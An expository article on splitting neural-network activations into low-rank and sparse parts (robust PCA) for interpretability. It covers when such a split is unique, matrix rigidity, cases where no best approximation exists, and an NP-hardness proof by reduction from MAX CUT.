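# Splitting neural network activations into sparse and low-rank parts: what can be guaranteed

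## What does it mean to split activations into a low-rank and a sparse part?

Sparse plus low-rank decomposition means writing a matrix as the sum of a low-rank matrix, whose columns all combine the same few patterns, and a sparse matrix, which is zero almost everywhere. It is also called robust PCA, because it grew out of attempts to make principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise a large table of numbers, work when some entries are badly wrong. In surveillance video, for example, the low-rank part captures the still background and the sparse part captures the people walking across it. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, would like to split a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in a similar way and interpret each part. It then matters whether only one split is possible, whether an algorithm can find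 it, and whether anyone can check the result.

### From activations to M = L + S

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At any chosen layer it holds a vector of m numbers for each token, the token's activation. Take n tokens, stand their vectors side by side as columns, and the result is the activation matrix M, with m rows and n columns. (Some authors put the tokens in the rows instead. Nothing in the mathematics depends on it.)

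The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its columns span. Every column of a rank-r matrix is a combination of the same r directions, so the matrix factors as UV, where U (m by r) holds the directions and V (r by n) holds the amount of each direction in each token. Measured data almost never have exactly low rank, so in practice we ask how closely a low-rank matrix can approximate them.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in which the u's are perpendicular unit vectors, the v's are too, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first r pieces gives a low-rank approximation of M. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, no other matrix of rank r has a smaller sum of squared differences from M, and this error is the sum of the squares of the dropped σ's. Principal component analysis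 (PCA) is the same operation after subtracting the average column. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, point out that the SVD is convenient when the number of directions needed is unknown, because asking for one more leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

The squared error is also PCA's weak point. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, warn that a single grossly corrupted entry can put PCA's estimate arbitrarily far from the true low-rank matrix. If the entry in row i, column j is enormous, missing it would add more squared error than missing everything else together, so the leading direction turns towards coordinate i. Whatever the other tokens have in common then moves to a later component or is left out of the approximation.

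Their alternative is to give the exceptions a matrix of their own, M = L + S, where L has low rank and S has few nonzero entries, of any size. They assume no knowledge of the subspace of L or its dimension, and none of where the nonzeros of S lie or how many there are. The equation by itself settles nothing, since L = M with S = 0 always satisfies it, and it has twice as many unknowns as measurements. Somebody has to state what a good split is. Gillis and Vavasis (2015), in *On the Complexity of Robust PCA and ℓ1-Norm Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*, set out two forms:

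- minimise rank(L) + λ‖S‖₀, subject to M = L + S;
- fix r, and minimise ‖M − L‖₀ over all matrices L of rank at most r.

Here ‖S‖₀, the l0 count, is the number of nonzero entries of S. With penalty λ, adding a dimension to L is worthwhile if it removes more than 1/λ nonzero entries from S. In the fixed-rank form, the user chooses r directly and S is what remains after subtracting L. Counts are awkward to optimise because shrinking an entry doesn't change the count until the entry reaches exactly zero. Many methods therefore instead use the l1 norm ‖S‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

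Both forms require exact equality, which real activations will not satisfy. *Sparse Plus Low Rank Matrix Decomposition* (Bertsimas, Cory-Wright and Johnson, 2023) instead caps the rank of L and the number of nonzeros in S. It then minimises the squared size of what remains after subtracting L and S, plus small penalties on the size of each. This allows for small noise spread over all entries, in addition to the two parts.

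### A 4-by-5 example

Gillis and Vavasis give an example small enough to check by hand. The rows are four films, the columns are five users, and a 1 means the user has watched the film. The first four users have all watched the first three films, which gives a block of ones. With zeros elsewhere, the matrix has rank one. They then change three zeros to ones, in row 2, column 5; row 4, column 1; and row 4, column 5.

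```
altered matrix     best rank-one fit by SVD          fewest exceptions
1 1 1 1 0          1.03  0.92  0.92  0.92  0.44      1 1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1 1          1.15  1.02  1.02  1.02  0.50      1 1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1 0          1.03  0.92  0.92  0.92  0.44      1 1 1 1 0
1 0 0 0 1          0.40  0.36  0.36  0.36  0.17      0 0 0 0 0
```

The SVD answer spreads the three changes over the whole matrix. All twenty of its entries differ from the entries they approximate, while the clean block is wrong in only three. The fourth film and the fifth user, which have no part in the original block, receive values between 0.17 and 0.50. The SVD answer still has the lower squared error, about 2.1 against 3 for the block. One error of size 1 adds as much to the squared error as a hundred errors of size 0.1, so minimizing it favours many small errors. The block has the lower sum of absolute errors, 3 against roughly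 4.6, and Gillis and Vavasis report that it is the best rank-one answer both by that sum and by the number of wrong entries.

The best split of the same matrix depends on the exchange rate λ between nonzeros and rank. S needs 15 nonzeros if the low-rank part has rank zero, 3 if it has rank one, 1 if it has rank two, and none if it has rank three, because the altered matrix itself has rank three. If we minimize rank plus λ times the number of nonzeros, the rank-one block is best for λ between 1/12 and 1/2. A rank-two matrix with a single exception is best between 1/2 and 1, and above 1 the best split has no sparse part. So the block is the right answer for someone who already believes the matrix contains one community and a few stray entries.

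### Three meanings of "sparse"

In the example, sparse means few nonzero entries. For activations, this would mean that occasionally one coordinate on one token takes a value that the shared directions don't explain. This assumption depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the activation space preserves the rank of L but spreads a spike in a single coordinate over many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, explains where the axes may be special. Inside a model's MLP blocks (the layers of individual neurons), a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. In the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, no operation singles out the axes. Based on this argument alone, entrywise sparsity is a more natural guess for the neurons than for the residual stream.

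Sparse can also mean that S is nonzero for only a few tokens. Those tokens' columns may be full, and the other columns are zero, which remains true under any rotation of the coordinates. *D-SLR* (Szolnoky, 2026) studies this version with the matrix transposed, so the exceptions are whole rows. A group of rows that does not fit the common directions pulls those directions away from the majority, and the rank has to grow to keep the error down. Szolnoky proves that storing the exceptional rows whole and leaving them out of the low-rank fit does not make the overall fit worse. An ordinary SVD can then fit the remaining rows. The proof does not extend to single entries, because setting single entries of L to zero generally raises its rank. The result also limits interpretation, because if an exceptional token can go entirely into S without making the fit worse, the fit provides no evidence about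 how much of that token's activation belongs to the shared part.

In current interpretability work, "sparse" most often means that few features are active on each token. Let D be a dictionary, a matrix whose columns are feature directions, with many more columns than the layer has coordinates. If each token uses only a few of these directions, then M = L + DZ, where each column of Z has few nonzero entries. DZ itself may have no zeros. Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish between having few active features on a token and having a sparse hidden state, which isn't required. Entrywise sparsity is the special case in which D is the identity matrix, so the features are the coordinates themselves.

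D has to be learned from the data, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a small neural network. Its encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function to produce a long vector f of non-negative numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder reconstructs the activation as x̂ = Df + b, where column j of D is the direction for latent j and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping f sparse, either through an l1 penalty on f or by keeping only the k largest latents. Older dictionary methods run a new search for f on every input. Barez and colleagues note that this does not scale to modern language models, whereas a trained encoder computes f directly. The standard SAE has no separate low-rank part L, except that the constant b, repeated in every column, forms a rank-one matrix,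 much like the average that PCA subtracts.

Two other lines of work have similar names and could be confused with this one. *HASSLE-free* (Makni, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's weight matrices, its learned parameters, into sparse and low-rank parts so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces attention layers, which move information between tokens, with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active on any token.

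### Why interpretability researchers want the split

Candès and colleagues suggest splitting a table of documents against words, which is close to the interpretability case. The low-rank part could capture the common words that all the documents use, and the sparse part the few key words that distinguish each document from the others. PCA also gives a low-rank part and a remainder, but it doesn't make the remainder sparse, so it doesn't produce a short list of key words.

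The sparse and low-rank parts of activations need to be interpreted differently. A latent or an entry in the sparse part is active on only some tokens, so a researcher can collect those tokens and look for what they have in common. This works badly for a direction that is present to some degree on nearly every token. The low-rank part also has no natural units. For any invertible r-by-r matrix R, the factors UR and R⁻¹V give the same L as U and V, so L determines a subspace but not the axes within it. PCA chooses perpendicular axes in order of variance, but this is a convention, and L gives no evidence that the model uses those axes. It is safer to study the subspace as a whole, for example by removing it and measuring how the model's predictions change.

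Existing tools mostly assume one kind of structure. Hänni and colleagues say that SVD and PCA make sense when there are at most as many features as dimensions, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when there are more features than dimensions and few are active at once. The sum L + DZ allows both kinds of structure in the same layer. Trained SAEs give some reason to want this, because some of their latents are active very often when they ought to be rare. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents "dense" if they are active on more than a tenth of tokens. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesise that activations contain a dense low-rank component which matters to the model's computation but does not suit a sparse description, and that a sparse dictionary forced to reproduce it ends up with dense latents.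 If they are right, an SAE on its own mixes the two kinds of structure, as PCA does.

### What a guarantee can promise

Anyone who reads meaning into L and S depends on three separate guarantees, and a method can have one of them without the others.

The split is not always unique. In the 4-by-5 matrix, the block is the only rank-one matrix that differs from it in only three entries. At rank two, there is a tie, because treating either the 1 in row 2, column 5 or the 1 in row 4, column 1 as the exception leaves a matrix of rank two. Both splits have the same rank and the same number of exceptions, so a better algorithm would not help choose between them. Theorems that rule out such ties for large matrices need conditions. The main one is incoherence, which requires the low-rank part L to spread over many coordinates and tokens.

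Another possible guarantee is that an algorithm finds the split. Even when the best split is unique, it can still be impractical to compute. Gillis and Vavasis prove that the fixed-rank problem is NP-hard even for rank one, with either the l0 count or the l1 norm, so no efficient algorithm solves every instance unless P equals NP. This worst-case result doesn't rule out methods that provably succeed on favourable kinds of matrices.

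The last is that the user can verify the success. Theorems about favourable matrices are of limited help here. Bertsimas and colleagues observe that performance guarantees for several fast methods rest on assumptions about the true L and S that are hard to check without already knowing L and S. The alternative is a certificate, a bound that the user computes from the given matrix after the fit. Szolnoky derives one for the whole-row problem that assumes nothing about the data. It bounds how much any other choice of rank and stored rows could improve on the score of the returned choice, so a bound of zero proves that no other choice scores better. Even a bound of zero doesn't prove that the best-scoring split is the one that produced the data, which again depends on whether the split is unique.

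## When is there only one such split?

Candès and colleagues show that splitting a matrix M into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S, so that M = L + S, needs further assumptions to have a unique answer. Their example is a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. It has rank one and only one nonzero entry, so it is both low-rank and sparse, and could equally well be assigned to L or S.

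A sparse part can also have low rank. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which S is zero except in its first column, where it cancels the first column of L. The first column of the sum M is then zero, and the rank of M is no higher than that of L. Someone who saw only M would take it for a low-rank matrix with no sparse part. In an activation matrix, S would have a single nonzero column if one token had exceptional values in all m coordinates.

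The split is therefore unique, or "identifiable" in statistical terms, only if L does not look sparse and S does not look low-rank. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure each requirement with a number. Both numbers are based on the small changes that could be made to L without raising its rank, or to S without adding nonzero entries.

### Changes that both parts can absorb

Suppose (L, S) is a correct pair and consider a slightly different pair with the same sum. Whatever we add to S, we must subtract from L. So we need to know which changes keep S as sparse as before and which keep L at rank r.

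Adding a matrix N to S creates no new exceptions if N is zero wherever S is zero. These matrices form a linear subspace, Ω(S), with one dimension for each nonzero entry of S.

If the factors in L = UV change by small amounts dU and dV, the product changes by dU·V + U·dV, plus a negligible term dU·dV. Every row of dU·V is a combination of the rows of L, and every column of U·dV is a combination of the columns of L. The sums of two such matrices form the tangent space T(L). The set of rank-r matrices is curved, and T(L) is the flat space that touches it at L, as a plane touches a sphere.

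If some nonzero N belongs to both Ω(S) and T(L), then S + tN and L − tN sum to M for every number t. S + tN is still sparse, and L − tN differs from some rank-r matrix by an amount of order t². That difference may rule out a second exact split, but it is easily hidden by noise in the data. For t = 0.01, an error of around 0.0001 in M is enough to hide a change of around 0.01 in the two parts.

If the two spaces meet only at zero, the sparse and low-rank parts cannot change in this way. *Learning the effect of latent variables in Gaussian Graphical models* (2018) makes this argument for infinitesimal changes.

 

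*Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (2010) uses the inverse function theorem to turn this into a guarantee, called local identifiability, that no other pair close to (L, S) has the same sum, rank and number of exceptions. *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices* (2012) applies the same test when a known dictionary multiplies the sparse part.

A locally unique split may not be the only one. Tanner, Thompson and Vary (2019), in *Matrix rigidity and the ill-posedness of Robust PCA and matrix completion*, give the example of matrices with just two nonzero entries, in different rows and columns. One entry can go into L and the other into S. In the 2-by-2 case, with the top left entry in L and the bottom right entry in S, every matrix in T(L) has a zero at the bottom right, which is the only place where a matrix in Ω(S) can be nonzero. The spaces meet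 only at zero, so the split is locally unique. Putting the top left entry in S and the bottom right entry in L gives another split with the same rank and the same number of exceptions.

The tie in the 4-by-5 film matrix at rank two is of the same kind. A third split also ties with the other two. In it, the shared pattern has a 2 in row 2, column 1, and the exception lowers it to 1. Each of the three splits is locally unique, and the matrix gives us no reason to prefer one.

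### The quantities μ and ξ

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare the two spaces by measuring matrices in two ways, by their largest singular value and by their largest absolute entry.

- μ(S) is the largest singular value that a matrix in Ω(S) can have if none of its entries exceeds 1 in absolute value. It is large when the support of S crowds into a few rows or columns.
- ξ(L) is the largest absolute entry that a matrix in T(L) can have if its largest singular value is at most 1. It is large when T(L) contains spiky matrices.

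The main result is that T(L) and Ω(S) share only the zero matrix if μ(S)ξ(L) < 1. To prove this, let N be a matrix in both spaces, with largest singular value σ and largest absolute entry a. Then a ≤ ξ(L)σ because N is in T(L), and σ ≤ μ(S)a because N is in Ω(S), so σ ≤ μ(S)ξ(L)σ. If μ(S)ξ(L) < 1, σ must be 0, so N is zero.

For a nonzero matrix M, μ(M) and ξ(M) can't both be small. M belongs to both Ω(M) and T(M), so μ(M)ξ(M) is at least 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this an uncertainty principle. The corner matrix attains the lower bound, with a product of exactly 1. The test is also stricter than necessary. In the 2-by-2 example, the tangent spaces meet only at zero even though the product is 1.

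μ(S) depends only on the positions of the exceptions, not their sizes, and ξ(L) depends only on the row and column spaces of L, not its singular values. For a square matrix, μ(S) is at most the largest number of nonzeros in any row or column of S. The corresponding bound on ξ(L) uses the incoherence of L.

To define incoherence, project the axis of coordinate i onto the column space of L and let pᵢ be the squared length of the projection. Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to r, so their average is r/m. Do the same for each token j with the row space of L, which gives numbers qⱼ with average r/n. L is incoherent with parameter μ₀ if

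pᵢ ≤ μ₀r/m for every coordinate, and qⱼ ≤ μ₀r/n for every token.

When μ₀ = 1, the column space is spread evenly over all coordinates and the row space over all tokens. If pᵢ = 1, the column space contains the axis of coordinate i, and μ₀ is at least m/r. (Many papers also call this parameter μ, but it is different from μ(S).) The recovery theorem of Candès and colleagues also requires that if all nonzero singular values of L were set to 1, no entry of the resulting matrix would exceed √(μ₀r/(mn)).

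Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that ξ(L) lies between √h and 2√h, where h is the largest of all the pᵢ and qⱼ. An incoherent L therefore has a small ξ, which allows more exceptions in S.

### Why the parameter count is not the obstacle

L and S may have too many unknowns for the split to be unique. The factors U and V of L contain r(m + n) numbers, but r² of these are redundant, because inserting an invertible r-by-r matrix and its inverse between the factors doesn't change their product. That leaves r(m + n − r) free parameters in L. With s nonzeros in S, the total is r(m + n − r) + s. *Compressed sensing of low-rank plus sparse matrices* (Tanner and Vary, 2020) uses this total as the model's number of degrees of freedom.

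Consider a layer with m = 2304 coordinates, n = 100,000 tokens and a low-rank part of rank r = 24. L has 24 × 102,280 = 2,454,720 free parameters, about 1.1 percent of the number of entries in M, which is 230,400,000. One exception per token in S adds another 0.04 percent, so by this measure there is plenty of data.

Alignment with the coordinates can still make the split non-unique. Suppose the column space of L contains the axis of coordinate i. Changing an entry in row i adds a multiple of that axis to one column, so the column stays in the same space. Every exception in row i can therefore be moved into L without increasing its rank. The new split has fewer exceptions than the true one, so even a perfect solver would not return the true one. This is worth checking in language models because they can have massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates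 on a few tokens.

The theorems can be compared by how many exceptions per token they allow. If the column space of L is spread equally over all 2304 coordinates, every pᵢ is 24/2304 = 1/96, so ξ(L) is at least √(1/96), or about 0.10. To keep the product ξ(L)μ(S) below 1, μ(S) must then be below 9.8. But μ(S) is at least s/√(mn), because a matrix with ones on the support of S and zeros elsewhere has a singular value at least that large. So s must be below about 149,000, or roughly 1.5 exceptions per token, however favourably they are placed.

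Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010), in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, get much further with a different measure. They project a matrix onto T(L), then onto Ω(S), and bound how much of its l1 norm can survive. A matrix in both spaces would survive whole. Let a and b be the largest numbers of exceptions in any column and any row, and let p and q be the largest pᵢ and qⱼ. For any positive balancing number ρ, define

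α = max(ρa, b/ρ) and β = p/ρ + ρq + √(pq).

If αβ < 1 for some ρ, the tangent spaces meet only at zero. If L is perfectly incoherent, the exceptions are spread evenly across the coordinates, and ρ = √(n/m), then αβ simplifies to 3ra/m. In the example, αβ is a/32, so the condition holds for up to 31 exceptions per token, about 1.3 percent of all entries.

If a single coordinate axis lies in the column space, then p = 1, α is at least ρa and β is at least 1/ρ, so αβ is at least a. The condition therefore fails for every S with one or more exceptions. L has as many free parameters as before, but the number of exceptions permitted per token has fallen from 31 to none.

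Chandrasekaran and colleagues analyze square matrices and state that their analysis extends to rectangular ones if the larger dimension replaces n. Hsu and colleagues reply that the smaller dimension should govern the bound, a correction that matters for wide matrices. The numbers above support them. The larger dimension would suggest that ξ(L) could be as low as √(24/100,000), about 0.015, but the 2304 coordinates alone keep it above 0.10.

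### Matrix rigidity

The rigidity of a given matrix M is the smallest number of entries that must change to reduce its rank to r. It equals the smallest possible number of exceptions in the fixed-rank problem. Valiant introduced rigidity in 1977 to study how large a circuit must be to compute a linear transformation.

The rigidity of an n-by-n matrix M is at most (n − r)². If M has rank below r, no entries need to change. Otherwise, choose r rows and r columns that cross in an invertible block G. Let A be the rest of the chosen rows and B the rest of the chosen columns. Replacing the remaining block, which has (n − r)² entries, with BG⁻¹A gives a matrix of rank r. Valiant proved that almost every matrix reaches this maximum. *Using Elimination Theory to construct Rigid Matrices* (Kumar, Lokam and colleagues, 2009) restates his proof in the language of algebraic geometry. It also shows that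 the matrices of rigidity at most s form a set of dimension n² − (n − r)² + s, which equals the parameter count for a square matrix.

The same reasoning gives (m − r)(n − r) for a rectangular matrix. In the 2304-by-100,000 example this is 227,945,280, or 98.9 percent of the entries. Random numbers therefore almost never have a split into 24 directions and a few exceptions, so if such a split reproduced a model's activations exactly, that would be a substantial fact about the model.

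Proving that one particular matrix is rigid is much harder. Kumar and colleagues construct matrices of maximal rigidity, but their entries are roots of unity of order around exp(n² log n). The survey *Recent Progress on Matrix Rigidity* (2020) describes these matrices as less explicit than researchers would like. In practice, finding an S with 10,000 nonzero entries shows that 10,000 exceptions are enough, but there may be no way to show that 9,000 are too few.

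### When no best split exists

An arbitrarily small change to a matrix can also lower its rigidity. Kumar and colleagues take an n-by-n matrix, with n at least 3, whose entries are nonzero in the first row and first column and zero elsewhere. Reducing it to rank one requires changing n − 1 entries, but some matrices arbitrarily close to it require changing only one.

Tanner and colleagues work out what this means for robust PCA. Their smallest example asks for the best approximation of a 3-by-3 matrix by a rank-one L and an S with one nonzero entry:

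```
    M                L                S
0   1   1       1/ε  1   1       -1/ε  0   0
1   0   0       1    ε   ε        0    0   0
1   0   0       1    ε   ε        0    0   0
```

Each row of L is a multiple of (1, ε, ε), so L has rank one. L + S equals M except in four entries, which are ε instead of 0, so the square root of the total squared error is 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the error is 0.02 and the corner entries of L and S are 100 and −100. With ε = 0.0001, the error is 0.0002 and the corner entries are 10,000 and −10,000.

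The error never reaches zero. The block in rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 2 has determinant −1, and so does the block in rows 1 and 3, columns 1 and 3. A single changed entry would have to make both determinants zero, so it would have to be the top-left entry, the only one the blocks share. But changing that entry leaves both determinants at −1, because the diagonally opposite entry in each block is zero. Every candidate can be improved on, so no best approximation exists. The set of low-rank plus sparse matrices is therefore not closed, meaning that a sequence in it can converge to a matrix outside it.

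The corner of M is zero, but a solver that stops after finitely many steps would return a huge shared value there and a huge exception that cancels it. These values would badly mislead someone interpreting the two parts.

The problem also occurs in larger matrices. Tanner and colleagues prove that the set is not closed for n-by-n matrices whenever r and s are at least 1 and (r + 1)(s + 2) ≤ n. They also prove this when s = p²r for a whole number p and (r + 2)^(3/2)·√s ≤ n, which for a fixed rank lets s grow in proportion to n². Adding columns of zeros extends the examples to wider matrices. For r = 24 and 2304 coordinates, the two results cover every s from 1 to 90, as well as s = 96 and s = 216. They conjecture that the true range extends almost to the maximal rigidity.

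They also ran four iterative solvers on two matrices of this type. The error shrank towards zero while the norms of L and S grew. They chose these matrices so that the solvers' default starting points would trigger the divergence. On random matrices from the larger family, they did not usually see it unless they started near a diverging sequence. The experiments show that the failure can happen in ordinary software, but they don't estimate how often it happens on real data.

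Penalties on the size of L and S, like those in the formulation of Bertsimas and colleagues, keep both parts finite. The answer then depends on the strength of the penalty, and the unpenalised problem still has no solution. Incoherence removes the difficulty itself. Tanner and Vary prove that the set is closed, and that the size of M limits the size of both parts, if L satisfies the incoherence condition with

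μ₀ < √(mn)/(r√s).

An incoherent L has no entry that is large compared with the whole matrix, so a sparse S can cancel only a little of it. In the 3-by-3 example, the threshold is 3 and the incoherence parameter of L is 3/(1 + 2ε²). This approaches 3 as ε shrinks, so any fixed limit below 3 excludes the sequence once ε is small enough. For the 2304-by-100,000 matrix, even a perfectly incoherent L meets the condition only if s is below mn/r² = 400,000, or an average of four exceptions per token. The condition guarantees that a best approximation exists, but there may be more than one.

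### What a unique L leaves open

Even when the data determine L completely, they leave open the invertible matrix R in L = UV = (UR)(R⁻¹V), and with it the directions inside L. Suppose a token's low-rank part is a·u₁ + b·u₂. It is equally well

½(a + b)·(u₁ + u₂) + ½(a − b)·(u₁ − u₂).

One researcher might study u₁ and u₂ while another studies their sum and difference, and either choice would reproduce every token exactly. With r = 24, the matrix R has r² = 576 entries to choose, which is the number subtracted in the parameter count.

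The same freedom appears in statistics, where L can summarise how hidden variables influence observed ones. *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* notes that infinitely many configurations of the hidden variables produce the same L and the same statistics for the observed variables. The rank of L gives the number of hidden variables but does not identify them.

The data determine each token's vector within the subspace, so a split can support the claim that two tokens have similar low-rank parts, but not, by itself, that the third direction represents politeness. The perpendicular axes of the SVD offer little help, because two axes with equal singular values can rotate freely in their plane, and when the values are close, a little noise can rotate the axes a lot. Identifying individual directions requires a further assumption, such as that each token uses only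 a few of them, which raises the separate question of when a dictionary is unique.

### Changing the budget

All of these uniqueness results fix the rank and the number of exceptions. The 3-by-3 matrix M above shows how much the split depends on that choice.

| Rank allowed in L | Exceptions allowed in S | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | one exact split, with everything in S |
| 1 | 1 | no best approximation |
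| 1 | 2 | two exact splits: L keeps either the first row or the first column |
| 2 | 0 | one exact split, with everything in L |

The choice remains when a penalty replaces the fixed budgets. Tanner and colleagues ran two convex solvers, which penalise the singular values of L and the l1 norm of S, on a close relative of M with a 2 in the corner and −1 in place of each 1. When the weight λ on S was low, the solvers put all five nonzero entries into S, and when it was high, they put everything into L, giving it rank two. No value of λ produced a rank-one L and an S with a single nonzero entry.

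Increasing r by one can reclassify many entries of a large activation matrix, because the extra dimension lets L absorb all the exceptions in any one row of S. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 tokens have an exceptional value in the same coordinate. These values may appear as 5,000 separate exceptions at r = 24 and as one more shared direction at r = 25. Reducing r usually reclassifies far more entries, because dropping a direction that spreads over all coordinates and tokens from L leaves errors in almost every entry. Before interpreting an entry as an exception, a researcher can refit with a slightly larger r and check whether the entry stays in S.

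## How hard is it to find the best split in the worst case?

Even when a matrix has exactly one best split, finding it may be hard. Trying every possible set of exceptions would take far too long. If each token in a 2304-by-100,000 activation matrix has one exceptional coordinate, there are 2304^100,000 ways to place the exceptions. An NP-hardness proof gives a reason to think that no method can find the best split quickly for every matrix.

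NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. For example, the question "Does this binary matrix differ from some rank-one binary matrix in at most 3 entries?" is in NP, because a computer that is given such a rank-one matrix can count the differences. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof.

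To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, we give a fast way to convert each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. A fast solver for the new problem would then give a fast solver for the old one, and for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that no such solver exists, but nobody has proved it. The argument applies only to solvers that are right on every instance, including the odd ones that the conversion produces, and "fast" refers to how the running time grows with the size of the instance.

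### Choosing rows and columns

Gillis and Vavasis start with a matrix M of zeros and ones and ask for the rank-one matrix L that differs from it in the fewest entries. Any rank-one matrix has the form xyᵀ. If we replace every nonzero number in x and y with 1, the zero entries of L stay zero and all the others become 1. A new 1 is wrong only where M has a 0, and the old nonzero entry was wrong there too. The replacement therefore never increases the number of differing entries, so we need only consider binary x and y. This problem is called rank-one binary matrix factorisation.

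L is now a rectangle of ones, given by a set of rows and a set of columns (which need not be adjacent). Let A = 2M − 1, with the 1 subtracted from every entry, so that A has +1 where M has 1 and −1 where M has 0. An empty rectangle leaves every 1 in M as an exception. Each 1 that the rectangle covers removes an exception, and each 0 that it covers adds one. Therefore

exceptions = (number of ones in M) − (sum of A over the rectangle).

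The altered film matrix has 15 ones. The block of three films and four users covers 12 of them and no zeros, which leaves 3 exceptions.

The best split is thus the rectangle over which A has the largest sum. The cut norm of A is the largest absolute value of such a sum. A fast solver for the rank-one problem could compute the cut norm in two runs, one on M and one on M with zeros and ones swapped, which replaces A with −A. So if the cut norm is hard to compute, the best rank-one split is too. Alon and Naor proved that the cut norm is hard to compute for matrices with entries −1, 0 and +1, but their proof doesn't apply to matrices without zeros, such as A.

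The same problem can also be stated in terms of graphs. If we link each film to the users who watched it, the rectangle is a subgraph that should be both large and densely linked. Small changes to this goal affect how hard the problem is. Gillis and Vavasis note that finding the densest subgraph of a prescribed size is NP-hard, but maximising the number of links divided by √(films × users) takes polynomial time.

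### The reduction from MAX CUT

It is easier to work with signs than with rectangles. Let N(A) be the largest value of uᵀAv when every entry of u and v is +1 or −1. To express this as a rectangle problem, put copies of A and −A into a larger matrix:

```
B =   A  -A
     -A   A
```

Choosing a row from the upper half of B corresponds to giving it the sign +1, and choosing it from the lower half corresponds to −1. If x₁ and x₂ mark the chosen rows in the two halves, and y₁ and y₂ the chosen columns, the sum over the rectangle is (x₁ − x₂)ᵀA(y₁ − y₂). The two differences can also contain zeros, but because the sum is linear in each entry, a zero can always be changed to at least one of the two signs without making the sum smaller. The largest rectangle sum in B is therefore N(A), and B, like A, contains only +1 and −1.

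Gillis and Vavasis then use a reduction from MAX CUT, a standard NP-hard problem, to prove that N(A) is hard to compute. The input to MAX CUT is a graph with node set V and edge set E, and the task is to divide the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

The recipe gives each edge p rows of A and each node p columns, so that A consists of p-by-p blocks. In the rows for an edge, the block for one endpoint is all +1 and the block for the other is all −1. Every other block is a Hadamard matrix H, which has entries +1 and −1 and perpendicular columns. For a triangle, the blocks are:

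```
             node 1   node 2   node 3
edge 1-2       +1       -1       H
edge 1-3       +1       H        -1
edge 2-3       H        +1       -1
```

Given a division of the nodes into two groups, let v be +1 on the columns of one group and −1 on the columns of the other. If an edge runs between the groups, the contributions of its two constant blocks have the same sign, and with the right sign in u each is p². If both endpoints are in the same group, the two blocks cancel. The constant blocks therefore contribute 2p² times the number of edges cut.

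Mixing signs within a node's columns does not help on these blocks. If tᵢ of node i's p columns have sign +1, the edge between i and j contributes at most 2p|tᵢ − tⱼ|. The sum of these bounds over all edges is a convex function of the t's, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every tᵢ is 0 or p and the nodes are therefore divided into two groups.

A may not contain zeros, so the construction uses Hadamard blocks instead. Their contribution is small for every choice of signs. The largest singular value of H is √p, and a vector of p signs has length √p, so a Hadamard block adds or subtracts at most √p · √p · √p = p^(3/2). A constant block can contribute p².

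There are fewer than |E||V| Hadamard blocks, so if the largest cut has c edges, N(A) lies within |E||V|p^(3/2) of 2p²c. Increasing c by one moves the centre of this range by 2p². The ranges for different values of c therefore do not overlap if 2|E||V|p^(3/2) < 2p², or equivalently p > |E|²|V|². Knowing N(A) is then enough to find c.

For the triangle, p must exceed 81. Taking p = 128, the next power of 2, makes the Hadamard matrices easy to build. The matrix A is then 384 by 384, each cut edge adds 32,768 to the sum, and the Hadamard blocks change the sum by at most about 13,000 in either direction. The triangle's largest cut has two edges, so the value is at most about 78,600, whereas a cut of three edges would give at least 85,200. The matrix grows quickly with the graph, but only polynomially in |E| and |V|, so it can be built in polynomial time. The cut norm, rank-one binary factorisation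 and the rank-one l0 problem are therefore all NP-hard.

### Absolute errors and higher ranks

The fixed-rank problem is still hard if we replace the count of exceptions with the sum of their absolute values. Suppose we approximate a matrix A of signs by xyᵀ, where x and y also contain only signs. Every wrong entry has an error of 2, and the sum of absolute errors is mn − xᵀAy. The smallest possible sum is mn − N(A), so finding it is as hard as finding N(A).

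Gillis and Vavasis show that letting an l1 solver use any real numbers in x and y, rather than only signs, does not give it a better or easier answer. With y fixed, the error is piecewise linear in each entry of x, so that entry can sit at a breakpoint, where L matches A exactly in some column of the entry's row. The sizes of the entries then fall into groups. If there is more than one group, consider two ways of rescaling all the groups except the one with the largest entries of x, one that keeps their signs and one that reverses them. A weighted sum of the two changes in error, with positive weights, is negative, so at least one of them lowers the error, and the solution was not optimal. An optimal solution therefore has a single group, which we can rescale to signs. This also makes any iterative l1 solver a heuristic for N(A), though it may stop at a local minimum.

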